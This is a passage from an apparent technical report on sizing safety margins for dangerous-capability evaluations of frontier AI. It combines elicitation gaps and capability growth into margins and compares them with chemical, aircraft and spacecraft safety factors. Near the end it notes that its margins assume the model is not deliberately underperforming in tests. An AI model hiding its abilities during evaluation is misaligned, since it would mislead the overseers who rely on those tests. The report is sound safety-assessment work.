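Under a power law, each doubling of the margin divides the exceedance probability by the same factor, so each tenfold cut in that probability takes log2(10)/(α − 1) more doublings. With α = 2.3, that is about 2.6 doublings. A lognormal distribution becomes normal when margins are measured in doublings, so each further tenfold cut takes fewer doublings than the one before. The table uses the IT figures for both distributions.

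| Chance of exceeding the margin | Power law, α = 2.3 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 doublings (2.1x) | 1.1 doublings (2.1x) |
| 1% | 3.6 doublings (12x) | 1.9 doublings (3.8x) |
| 0.1% | 6.2 doublings (72x) | 2.6 doublings (5.9x) |
| 0.01% | 8.7 doublings (425x) | 3.1 doublings (8.5x) |

An exponential tail always has a finite mean and variance, so a developer can safely average its errors measured in doublings even if α is below 2. The developer needs to know whether the tail of those errors falls like a normal distribution, like an exponential one, or more slowly than both.

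Errors measured in percentage points can't have a fat tail, because a model that scored 5% can't turn out to be more than 95 points better. This limit comes from the test and doesn't apply to the model's real ability.

The size of an error can depend on which version of a test is used to measure it. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared six systems' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with their scores on its harder successor. The gap between the two versions was roughly constant in log-odds but not in percentage points. Costa also compared seven systems on two versions of METR's time horizon and found a slope of 1.2 on a log scale (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A figure of 2.6 doublings per tenfold cut would therefore become 3.1.

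### Why very large errors might be common

Enhancements such as better prompts, tools and training tend to multiply one another's effects, both in the elicitation gap, E, and in growth between tests, G. This alone is a reason to expect a lognormal distribution, which usually results when many independent factors multiply. For the tail in doublings to be fatter than a lognormal gives, one factor has to be able to dominate the others.

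Supplying one missing skill can cause a large jump in a model's success rate. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them but only 1% of the time at the tenth. It completes the whole task about 0.9% of the time. If someone supplies a tool that raises the last step to 99%, the model completes the task 90% of the time, a gain of 6.9 in log-odds. If the model had instead managed 90% on every step, raising one step to 99% would have increased its success rate only from 35% to 38%. The jump from 0.9% to 90% counts towards E if an outsider supplies the skill and towards G if the next model learns it.

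For G, the length of the exposure period is another source of large errors. If capability doubles every four months and the delay in installing safeguards is exponentially distributed with a mean of two months, growth during the delay follows a power law with α of about 3.9. An occasional very long delay by the developer is enough to produce a large error, even if nothing unusual happens to the models.

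AI that speeds up AI research also affects mainly G, and could make its tail even fatter. A faster rate multiplies the number of doublings, so uncertainty about the rate may make the number of doublings lognormally distributed. The growth ratio itself would then have a tail that is eventually fatter than any power law's. At ordinary confidence levels the effect is modest. For example, if median growth is 2.25 doublings and there is a one-in-ten chance of more than 3.4, the 99th percentile is 4.3 doublings for a normal distribution and 4.8 for a lognormal one.

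### What holds errors down

Computing power limits G better than it limits E. A developer knows roughly how many chips it will have in nine months, so it can bound growth from larger training runs, though not from better methods. An attacker's budget limits how many tokens they can buy, but new scaffolding may cost almost nothing.

Frequent tests limit G too. If a developer tests a model and acts after two doublings, the trend can't carry the model eight doublings past its last score. Frequent tests limit E much less, because a developer that uses the same weak software every month will keep making the same mistake. To limit E, the developer has to change how it tests.

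The case for a thin tail is therefore stronger for G, as long as the developer tests and acts on time. E has no comparable mechanism to stop a large error from growing or remaining hidden.

### How far forecasts missed

Forecasts of AI test scores provide the longest public record of errors about AI capability. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports on a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best scores on four tests about a year ahead. Progress was much faster than they expected on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition math problems. It was somewhat faster on a video test and somewhat slower on a test of robustness to manipulated images.

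Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a later survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress.

| Test and year | Forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.9 |
| MMLU, 2022 | 57.1% | 68% | +10.9 | +0.5 |
| Cybench (hacking), 2025 | 62% | 82% | +20 | +1.0 |
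| OSWorld (computer use), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.6 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software), 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.5 |

The largest error was on MATH, where the 50.3% result came out on the same day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high if it had resolved a day earlier.

Both 2022 outcomes in the table fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. This is weaker evidence of fat tails than it seems, because the contest's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, and Steinhardt notes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that novices usually make their 95% intervals too narrow. But narrow intervals explain only part of the error. A separate group with a good track record and no such limit put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of its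 forecast for 2026, four years later.

Forecasters can also learn. The 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU, but the contest's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again.

Errors in the 2025 survey were mostly moderate. The largest error on a test was for hacking, the test closest to a dangerous capability. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was, because OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and later respondents could take that into account. The biggest surprise was the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, which has no upper limit. It reached $30.4 billion against a forecast of $16 billion, an error of 0.9 doublings.

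Several misses can have one cause. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament that included questions on MATH, MMLU, a reading test and a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on general questions, had given the four outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. Language models improved at everything at once, so the four results are closer to one surprise than to four, and multiplying their probabilities, which gives about 1 in 32,000, is misleading.

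Not all errors are in the same direction. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the project's own graph. However, the graph contained a mistake, and growth was 1.04 times the pace forecast by the model it was supposed to show.

This evidence bears mainly on G, and only indirectly, because outsiders were predicting the best public score, while a developer has private information about its own next model. The 18-point rise in MATH scores in 2023 also bears on E. Steinhardt attributed about 8 of those points to training a model to lay out its solutions step by step, which its developers had done to make its answers easier to read, not to teach it new skills.

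### Jumps and steady trends

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The method, set out in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in that time, which is a jump of 95 years.

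Clear jumps of more than a century occurred in 32% of the trends. They made up 1.4% of the data points but 14% of all progress. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are a loose upper bound for technology in general. Neither of the two AI trends (chess ratings and image recognition) had a jump of even ten years.

In a field that doubles every few months, it is more useful to measure jumps in doublings than in years of progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, or 2.3 doublings. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best liner, or 2 doublings. Intercontinental missiles were about 5 doublings faster than the fastest aircraft, and nuclear weapons had about 11 doublings more explosive power per unit of weight than earlier explosives. These are hand-picked extremes,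 so nobody can fit a tail to them, and Grace lists the distribution of step sizes as an open question. But they show that a single step can be very large even on a log scale.

The Atlantic flight produced a jump for the same reason that gaining the missing skill does in the ten-step task. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't affect the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace points out that someone tracking the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the later jump from missiles. A developer can look for coming jumps in a similar way by testing each step of a dangerous task separately. A model that fails the whole task but passes nine of the ten steps needs a wider margin than one that fails every step.

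Grace also found that jumps and faster growth tend to come together. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as such a change. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, the jump J and the doubling time d are not independent, and a developer that has just seen a jump should expect faster growth before the next test.

Recent AI trends look much smoother. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A straight line fitted to the 13 record-setting reasoning models in its table leaves residuals with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about one month of progress. OpenAI's o1 was the furthest above the line, by 1.6 points, or six weeks of progress.

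A developer using the earlier trend would have made a much larger error. In June 2024 the best score was 130.0, and models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year. At that rate, the best score would have reached 133.0 by 17 December, when o1 scored 142.7. The error was 9.7 points, or 19 months of progress at the old rate, whereas o1 was six weeks ahead of the other trend.

Growth errors may therefore be a mixture, with small deviations most of the time and a very large one when the trend changes. A sample of small deviations from one period provides almost no evidence of how often trends change. The residuals are also smaller than the error in the scores themselves, whose 90% intervals usually extend 2 or 3 points either way. Lewis pointed out that other curves fit the data just as well, and using one of them for the index would change the residuals.

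A jump can also come from a new measurement. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April 2026, when METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Less than three weeks later, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so a single update covered most of the growth expected over eight months.

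### Rare failures in a single model

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the closest direct test of tail shapes. A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. Jones and colleagues wanted to use the small test to predict the worst responses after release.

For each request, the method estimates the probability p, however small, that the model gives a harmful answer. It converts p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumes that the highest scores have an exponential tail, an assumption taken from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores and extends the line.

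Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is one in a million at the top 1% of requests and one in 10,000 at the top 0.1%. The logarithm −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under the method's assumption, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have a probability of about 0.2%, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%. A developer that saw no harmful answer in its test could still expect some after release.

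Jones and colleagues compared this method with one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. In tests on chemical and biological misuse, the exponential tail underestimated the worst probability 34% of the time and the normal distribution 72% of the time. When forecasting the share of requests that would be especially dangerous, the normal distribution was typically off by a factor of several thousand and the exponential tail by a factor of about six.

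This is a reason not to assume that a distribution that looks normal in the middle is also normal in the tail. But the comparison doesn't isolate the shape of the tail, because one method used only the ten highest scores and the other used all of them. The normal distribution might have done better if Jones and colleagues had fitted it to only the top scores.

It covers only one part of E, the part from testing fewer requests than users will send. It measures the spread across requests to one model, but a safety margin depends on the spread across assessments of different models. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones and contained the same kinds of request. Real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and may use tools that the testers never tried.

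### How little a short record can establish

A developer's own record can only put an upper bound on the probability p that an assessment's error exceeds the margin. If the developer has made n independent assessments, the chance that none of the errors exceeded the margin is (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% is about 3/n, so a record with no such errors gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n.

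| Assessments without an exceedance | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Supporting a claim of 1% takes about 300 assessments with no exceedance. A developer that assesses four models a year for three dangers would need 25 years to run that many, and by then its first results would describe obsolete models and methods. A single exceedance raises the number needed to about 470.

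A short record also can't reveal the shape of the tail. Suppose errors follow the IT power law, but a developer believes they are lognormal and sets its margin at 3.8x. It expects the margin to fail 1% of the time, but the true rate is 4.6%. After 20 independent assessments, the developer still has a 39% chance of having seen no failure.

These calculations assume independence, which is unrealistic for assessments that share software and staff. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With 50 assessments from each of six developers and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 10.8. The 300 assessments then count as about 28 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%. Even this bound is too low if all six developers overlook the same method.

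For any exceedance probability much below 10%, the developer must assume the tail's shape. An exponential tail in doublings is a sensible default for E, because one missing skill can cause a very large error that frequent testing doesn't correct. The slope is unknown, and 2.6 doublings per tenfold cut in exceedance probability is only a placeholder borrowed from IT projects. For G, a normal spread around the current trend is reasonable if the developer adds a separate probability that the trend changes or a model jumps ahead of it. The developer should not estimate that probability from a period in which neither happened.

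## Calculating a margin: a worked example

This example combines an elicitation gap and a growth rate into one margin, measured in doublings of effective compute. A doubling can come from using twice as many chips, from a method that needs half the compute, or from a combination of the two. The inputs are illustrative, so developers should not adopt the resulting margin as their own.

### The inputs

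The elicitation gap, E, has a median of 2.32 doublings, or 5x. This figure comes from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, in which most enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. The standard deviation is 1 doubling, which implies a 10% chance that the gap exceeds 12x and about a 2% chance that it exceeds 20x. This is pessimistic for a competent developer, which already uses most known methods in its own tests.

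Growth between tests, G, is based on Anthropic's illustrative baseline of 9x a year and an exposure period of nine months. A factor of 9 is 3.17 doublings, so growth over nine months is 2.38 doublings, or 5.2x. The standard deviation of G is 0.8 doublings, assuming standard deviations of 0.8 doublings a year for the growth rate and two months for the exposure period.

The growth rate may well be too low. Epoch AI (2026) finds that compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, while Anthropic's baseline assumes 3x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of progress in methods, which work out to roughly 2.8x, 3x and 4x a year. Multiplying these by 5x gives total growth of 14x to 20x a year.

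Epoch AI also gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for the growth in compute. Over nine months, that range contributes a standard deviation of 0.13 doublings. Almost all of the 0.8 therefore comes from uncertainty about progress in methods and about how long the developer will take to act.

### Combining the two errors

Suppose for now that E and G are independent and that both are normally distributed in doublings. Their medians add up to 4.70 doublings. Their standard deviations don't add, but their squares do, so the standard deviation of the sum is

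√(1² + 0.8²) = 1.28.

The margin is then

B = 4.70 + 1.28·z,

where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share p of a normal distribution above it. For p = 5%, z is 1.645 and the margin is 6.8 doublings, or about 110x. For p = 1%, z is 2.326 and the margin is 7.7 doublings, or about 205x. (A "95% margin" here means one that the total error exceeds 5% of the time. How to choose that percentage is a separate question.)

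Most of this margin, 4.70 doublings or 26x, covers error that the developer expects. The remaining 2.1 doublings, or 4.3x, cover the chance that the error is larger than expected. The 110x total is the product of 5x for the typical elicitation gap, 5.2x for typical growth and 4.3x for the spread. A developer could instead multiply its test score by 5 and divide the margin by 5, but it would still have to act at the same point.

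If the dangerous threshold were at 10^28 operations of effective compute, the 95% alert threshold would be at about 9 × 10^25. Effective compute growing 9x a year would take almost 26 months to get from the alert threshold to the dangerous one. So the developer would have to act on a model that, going by its test score, is more than two years short of being dangerous. The developer should check the inputs carefully before accepting a margin this large.

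### A fatter tail

For E, an exponential tail is a safer assumption than a normal one. The simplest way to add it is to keep the normal distribution up to its 90th percentile, which is 6.34 doublings, and use an exponential tail beyond it. With the exponent of 2.3 that Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimated for IT costs, the margin for any p below 10% is

B = 6.34 + log2(0.1/p)/1.3.

| Chance of exceeding the margin | Normal | Exponential tail |
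|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 doublings (81x) | 6.3 doublings (81x) |
| 5% | 6.8 doublings (110x) | 7.1 doublings (140x) |
| 1% | 7.7 doublings (205x) | 8.9 doublings (480x) |
| 0.1% | 8.7 doublings (400x) | 11.5 doublings (2,800x) |

At 95% the choice of tail hardly matters, but at 99.9% it changes the margin by a factor of seven. The exponent is only a placeholder. The 99% margin would be about 375x with an exponent of 2.5 and about 655x with 2.1.

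This method gives the whole sum a fat tail, although the case for a fat tail is stronger for E than for G. Giving the exponential tail to E alone and leaving G normal changes the margins only slightly, to 8.8 doublings at 99% and 11.4 at 99.9%, because the fatter tail produces nearly all the extreme totals.

### Why two 95% margins make a 99% margin

One team may estimate elicitation (E) and another growth (G), and each may report its own 95% margin. These margins are 3.97 doublings (16x) for E and 3.69 (13x) for G. Adding them gives 7.66 doublings, or about 200x, but the 95% margin for the sum of E and G is only 110x. If the errors are independent, the sum will exceed 7.66 doublings about 1% of the time, so the developer has unintentionally set a 99% margin.

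Adding the two margins overstates the total needed, because two independent errors are rarely both large at once. The added margins come to (1 + 0.8)z = 1.8z doublings, but the standard deviation of the summed errors is only 1.28 doublings, which calls for a margin of 1.28z. At 95% confidence, the excess is 0.85 doublings, or a factor of 1.8.

Spacecraft engineers have measured this effect. In *Resource Management and Contingencies in Aerospace Concurrent Engineering*, Karpati, Hyde and colleagues describe how thermal designers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center assume the worst heat from the environment, the most degraded coatings, the highest power use and the least favourable orbit, all at once. They compared the resulting predictions with readings from 209 temperature sensors on seven missions. The worst-case predictions almost always held, but the average reading was 16°C below them.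 Protecting against a combination that almost never occurs requires extra mass and power, and they suggest that the money spent on this might have paid for other missions.

One advantage of adding margins is that it works without any knowledge of how the errors are related. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) explains this in its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018). Suppose there is less than a 10% chance that a food contains more than 10 mg/kg of a chemical, and less than a 5% chance that someone eats more than 0.2 kg of it a day. The chance that the person takes in more than 2 mg a day is then below 15%, because that would require exceeding at least one of the two limits.

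By the same reasoning, adding two 95% margins guarantees at least 90% coverage, however E and G are related. A developer that wants to guarantee 95% can add two 97.5% margins, which gives 8.2 doublings, or 300x. EFSA's *Risks for animal and human health* used this method for a group of industrial contaminants and noted that it gives much wider bounds than a full probabilistic assessment would.

E and G could well be related. Better scaffolding reveals more of what the old model can do, and the developer may also build it into the next model. Karpati and colleagues report a similar effect in spacecraft, where growth in one subsystem makes others grow too.

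### Changing the inputs

Each row in the next table changes the baseline only as described. In every row, the standard deviation of G stays at about a third of its median, and the exponential tail starts at that row's 90th percentile.

| Inputs | 95%, normal | 99%, normal | 99%, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.8 (110x) | 7.7 (205x) | 8.9 (480x) |
| Growth of 15x a year | 7.6 (190x) | 8.5 (365x) | 9.6 (780x) |
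| Growth of 81x a year (doubled pace) | 10.2 (1,160x) | 11.5 (2,830x) | 12.1 (4,240x) |
| Exposure period of 6 months | 5.8 (55x) | 6.5 (93x) | 7.9 (240x) |
| Better elicitation (median gap 2x, standard deviation 0.5) | 4.9 (30x) | 5.6 (48x) | 7.1 (140x) |
| 6 months and better elicitation | 3.8 (14x) | 4.3 (20x) | 6.1 (68x) |
| Correlation of 0.5 between E and G | 7.3 (155x) | 8.3 (320x) | 9.3 (610x) |
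| Uncertain threshold (standard deviation 1) | 7.4 (165x) | 8.5 (355x) | 9.3 (645x) |

The growth rate has the largest effect, and one estimate makes even 81x a year look possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that methods improve 16x to 60x a year, including gains after pretraining. With 5x more compute a year, the lower figure gives 80x. But this estimate measures how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, so the estimate probably overstates G for a leading developer.

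A developer can improve elicitation or test more often, and in this example better elicitation reduces the margin more. Cutting the typical elicitation gap from 5x to 2x and halving its spread reduces the 95% margin from 110x to 30x. Testing every three months instead of every six shortens the exposure period to six months, which alone reduces the margin to 55x. Doing both reduces it to 14x.

After both improvements, the shape of the tail raises the 99% margin more than threefold, from 20x to 68x, compared with a little over twofold at the baseline. The effect is larger because the slope of the tail stays the same while everything else shrinks. Better testing might well make very large errors rarer too, but there is no record yet that could confirm it.

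A correlation of 0.5 and an uncertain threshold each add about half a doubling to the margin at 95%, and both matter less than a modest error in the growth rate. A standard deviation of 1 for the threshold means the developer is 80% sure of its position to within a factor of 2.4 either way.

The table treats each growth rate as if the developer knew that it applied. In reality it may face, say, an 80% chance of the baseline rate and a 20% chance of the doubled one. The sum is then no longer normal, and the easiest way to find the margin is a Monte Carlo simulation:

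1. Draw a value of E at random from its distribution.
2. Pick the growth rate, with a 20% chance of the doubled one, and draw a value of G.
3. Add the two and record the total.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times and sort the totals. The 5,000th largest is the 95% margin.

The resulting margin is about 8.4 doublings (340x) at 95% and 10.2 doublings (1,160x) at 99%. A one-in-five chance of faster growth triples the 95% margin. The EFSA guidance notes that free software can easily run such a simulation, and a spreadsheet is enough in simple cases.

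### What would justify a buffer of 4x or 6x

With the baseline inputs, the total error exceeds a 6x buffer about 95% of the time and a 4x buffer about 98%.

Much more favourable inputs would make these buffers large enough. At 9x growth a year, each of these combinations gives a 95% margin equal to the buffer:

| Buffer | Typical elicitation gap | Gap exceeded one time in ten | Exposure period |
|---|---|---|---|
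| 4x | None | None | 4.9 months |
| 4x | 1.5x | 1.9x | 3 months |
| 6x | None | None | 6.3 months |
| 6x | 1.5x | 2.2x | 4 months |

These conditions are demanding but not unreasonable. A developer would need thorough elicitation, safeguards ready in advance, and a track record showing that outsiders rarely elicit more than twice the capability its own testers did.

Anthropic's 6x buffer came with a test after every 4x increase in effective compute, so faster growth brought the next test forward rather than just using up more of the margin. In that first policy, Anthropic said that higher danger levels might need a test after every 2x, or a more conservative buffer to allow for progress in elicitation. Testing after every 2x would have left 3x in the worst case for the elicitation gap and the time spent testing, compared with 1.5x under the actual rule. Even 3x is less than the typical elicitation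 gap assumed here.

The policy also covered the case where a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown. Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones. It expected that, because of the buffer, it would usually not need to withdraw the model. That expectation is reasonable if gaps are around 1.5x, but not if they are often 5x or more.

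### When the record is too short

So far the example has treated the median and standard deviation as known, but a real developer has to estimate them from past assessments. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* points out that when the distribution is uncertain, a larger factor is needed to cover the same share of cases.

Standard statistics can supply the correction if the errors are roughly normal. Suppose the mean of 4.70 and the standard deviation of 1.28 came from ten past values of the total error. The 95% margin then rises from 110x to about 145x, and the 99% margin from 205x to about 360x. With only four past values, the 99% margin would be around 2,350x, mostly because the developer has so little data.

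The usual fallback is a fixed factor, F, which experts agree on in advance and apply to every case. The developer acts once the measured level reaches T/F. Toxicologists, aircraft engineers and spacecraft designers use fixed factors.

### The hundredfold factor for chemicals

Toxicologists estimate a safe human dose by taking the highest dose that had no visible effect on laboratory animals and dividing it by 100. Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed this in 1954, according to *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility*. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces the number's later history.

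The choice of 100 was arbitrary. At first it was supposed to cover differences between animals and people, differences among people, and the combined effect of several chemicals. By the early 1980s regulators had dropped the last of these and explained the factor as 10 for each of the other two, multiplied together. Toxicologists later divided each 10 into one part for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and another for how strongly the body reacts to it. Renwick, who proposed the division, chose parts that still multiplied to 100 so that adopting them would not require "a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

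Martin and colleagues argue that multiplying two factors of 10 does not necessarily give a very cautious result, because each factor was meant to be adequate rather than to cover the worst case. In one data set they review, a factor of 10 covered 71% of the differences between rats and humans, but only 49% of those between mice and humans.

This matters because, if two independent errors have the same spread, multiplying two factors that each cover 95% of cases gives 99% coverage, but multiplying two that each cover 71% gives only 78%. In the studies that Martin and colleagues review, estimates of the share of chemicals that need a safety factor above 100 range from under 5% to nearly 40%, depending largely on the distributions assumed. Martin and colleagues estimate 15–20% for rat studies.

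*Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026), which EFSA published in October, nevertheless keeps the factor of 100 for chemicals without better data and calls for an international review of its basis. The guidance notes that changing the factor would need international agreement because regulators use it worldwide.

Two features of the toxicologists' system would suit AI. First, assessors replace each part of the factor with real data as soon as they have them. Second, they use a larger factor when the test is weak. If even the lowest dose in a study caused harm, for example, Bennekou and colleagues recommend an extra factor equal to the spacing between the doses, provided the study is otherwise reliable. Additional factors are common. Of the 46 assessments covered by *Scientific Basis of Tolerable Daily Intake Derivation in Japan*, more than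 half used a total factor above 100, and the most common was 1,000. An AI developer could similarly add a factor when its testers did no fine-tuning or stopped while scores were still rising.

The factor of 100 itself has no bearing on AI. It equals 6.6 doublings, which is close to the 95% margin in the example only by coincidence.

### The factor of 1.5 for aircraft

US rules require an aircraft's structure to withstand 1.5 times the highest load its designers expect in service. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* (Zipay, Modlin and Larsen) found no single origin for the number. In the early 1920s the factor was nominally 2. The US Air Corps introduced 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tails, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. One reason was that aircraft built to roughly this standard were already flying safely.

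The factor covers loads above the expected maximum, bending under such loads, and parts that are thinner than the engineers assumed but still within tolerance. Zipay and colleagues stress that it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in materials or manufacturing errors, each of which has its own controls. Many engineers mistakenly think the factor covers these too.

A factor of 1.5 would be far too low for AI. It amounts to 0.6 doublings, or about two months of growth at the baseline rate. More importantly, it leaves out errors of analysis, the main thing E has to cover. Aircraft engineers can use 1.5 because they test their materials separately and have decades of flight data on loads.

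NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* sets minimum safety factors, which a project may reduce only if an engineering risk assessment justifies the reduction. A similar rule for AI would require a developer that wants a smaller margin to show that it is justified.

### Growth allowances for spacecraft

Satellites tend to get heavier as engineers work out the design, and a rocket can lift only so much, so designers reserve some mass from the start. Of the three practices, this is the closest to a margin for AI. An early example is NASA's *1976 JSC Evaluation Of SPS Vol2* (1976), on a proposed solar power satellite. It put the usual weight growth of aerospace vehicles at 5% to 50%, and the engineers chose 50% because the design was so advanced.

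The modern practice divides the reserve in two. The growth allowance covers the increase that engineers expect, based on past projects and on how mature the design is, and the margin covers anything beyond that. In the example above, the corresponding parts are the expected 4.7 doublings and the 2.1 for the spread. Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for ANSI/AIAA S-120A-2015, Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2018), a US Air Force document, sets out how much of the two together a project should still have at each stage:

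| Stage | Allowance plus margin, as a share of current mass |
|---|---|
| Start of work | over 30% |
| Preliminary design review | over 21% |
| Critical design review | over 12% |
| Released design | over 5% |
| Final | over 1% |

The Air Force document also warns engineers not to confuse growth with measurement uncertainty. The growth allowance is never negative, while a measurement can be wrong in either direction.

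Past contracts suggest that allowances of this kind are too small. In *Satellite Mass Growth*, MacKenzie and Burgess (2016) compared the standard's 2006 edition with 21 US military and intelligence satellite contracts from 1980 onwards. The standard allowed 25% mass growth for entirely new structures and mechanisms, but actual growth was 46% on follow-on contracts and 89% on contracts won in competition. The comparison is a little unfair because the actual figures include some changes in requirements that the allowance was not meant to cover. MacKenzie and Burgess suggest that follow-on designs grew less partly because their builders had less reason to promise an unrealistically light satellite to win the work.

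The spacecraft percentages are as unsuitable for AI as the aircraft factor, since 30% is only 0.4 doublings, but the method behind them suits AI better. Engineers base the reserve on a record of past growth, set aside more for new designs than for familiar ones, and release it in stages as uncertainty falls. An AI developer could likewise use a larger factor for a half-trained model than for one it is about to release. However, the developer would have no final measurement to check the reserve against, as engineers do when they weigh a finished satellite.

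### Building a fixed factor for AI

A developer with almost no record can build the factor from separate parts, as toxicologists do, instead of picking a single arbitrary number. It can then replace each part when it has a better estimate. With the baseline inputs, the parts are 5x for elicitation, 5.2x for growth and 4.3x for the spread.

The growth part needs the least guesswork, because the developer knows its own testing schedule and can recalculate whenever the schedule or the trend changes. Retesting even one model with a larger budget and better software gives a first check on the 5x for elicitation. If a series of retests later supports a typical gap of 2x with half the spread, the elicitation part falls to 2x and the spread part to 2.9x, which makes the whole factor 2 × 5.2 × 2.9, or about 30x.

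The developer also has to state what the factor leaves out. The most serious omission in this example is the possibility that the model deliberately does badly in tests, because the assumed values of E come from better methods of using models that were not hiding their abilities. When assessors cannot quantify an uncertainty, the EFSA guidance requires them to say that their conclusion depends on an assumption, and forbids them to call the uncertainty "minor" or "unlikely". Assessors who feel able to use such words have some idea of the size of the effect, and should include it in the calculation as a number. A developer that adopted the 110x margin would therefore have to add that it holds only if the model was not hiding its abilities.

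## Choosing the confidence level and acting when a model enters the margin

In the worked example with a fat tail, a margin that fails 5% of the time is 7.1 doublings of effective compute wide, and one that fails 0.1% of the time is 11.5 doublings wide. At the baseline growth of 9x a year, effective compute doubles every 3.8 months, so the stricter margin triggers safeguards almost a year and a half earlier. Whether the stricter margin is worthwhile depends on how the drawbacks of acting early compare with the harm that acting late could allow.

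### Setting early action against late action

Let c be the cost of widening the margin by one doubling, and L the expected loss if a model passes the dangerous threshold before the developer has acted. The best margin is the B that minimises

c·B + L·P(E + G > B).

Each further doubling adds c to the first term. It also cuts the second term, by L times the probability that the total error falls within that doubling. The developer should stop where the two effects balance, which is where the probability density of the total error, f, satisfies

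f(B) = c/L.

Suppose safeguards cost $10 million a month, mostly in legitimate work that they slow down or block. A doubling lasts 3.8 months, so c is $38 million. L is smaller than the cost of a catastrophe, because most unprotected models would not cause one. If a catastrophe would cost $380 billion and a dangerous, unprotected model has a 1% chance of causing it, L is $3.8 billion, or 100 times c. (All these figures are invented.)

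The developer then needs the margin at which the density is 0.01. With the normal distribution from the worked example, that margin is 8.1 doublings, and the exceedance probability is 0.44%. With the exponential tail, the density is always 0.90 times the exceedance probability, so that probability is 1.1% and the margin is 8.8 doublings.

| L divided by c | Normal: margin | Normal: p | Exponential tail: margin | Exponential tail: p |
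|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.1 doublings | 0.44% | 8.8 doublings | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.0 doublings | 0.035% | 11.3 doublings | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | 9.8 doublings | 0.003% | 13.9 doublings | 0.011% |

With the fatter tail, the margin should be wider, but p should also be higher, because each doubling of the margin adds less safety. So a developer shouldn't set p to a round number such as 1% before considering the tail.

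With the normal distribution, a margin is worth having only if L is at least about seven times c. Most of the margin covers errors that the developer expects, and below that ratio it is better to accept the loss than to cover them.

The formula treats every failure as equally bad. If each doubling of lateness adds a loss of k, the best margin B instead satisfies P(E + G > B) = c/k. The tail of E + G then affects the margin B but not the failure probability p.

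### Risk thresholds as a source for p

Someone who doesn't want to assign a monetary value to a catastrophe can start from a risk threshold. Let R be the highest acceptable chance of a given harm per year, and h the chance that a dangerous, unprotected model causes it. If one exposure period is a year, p should be no higher than R/h. For example, if R is one in 10,000 and h is 1%, p should be at most 1%.

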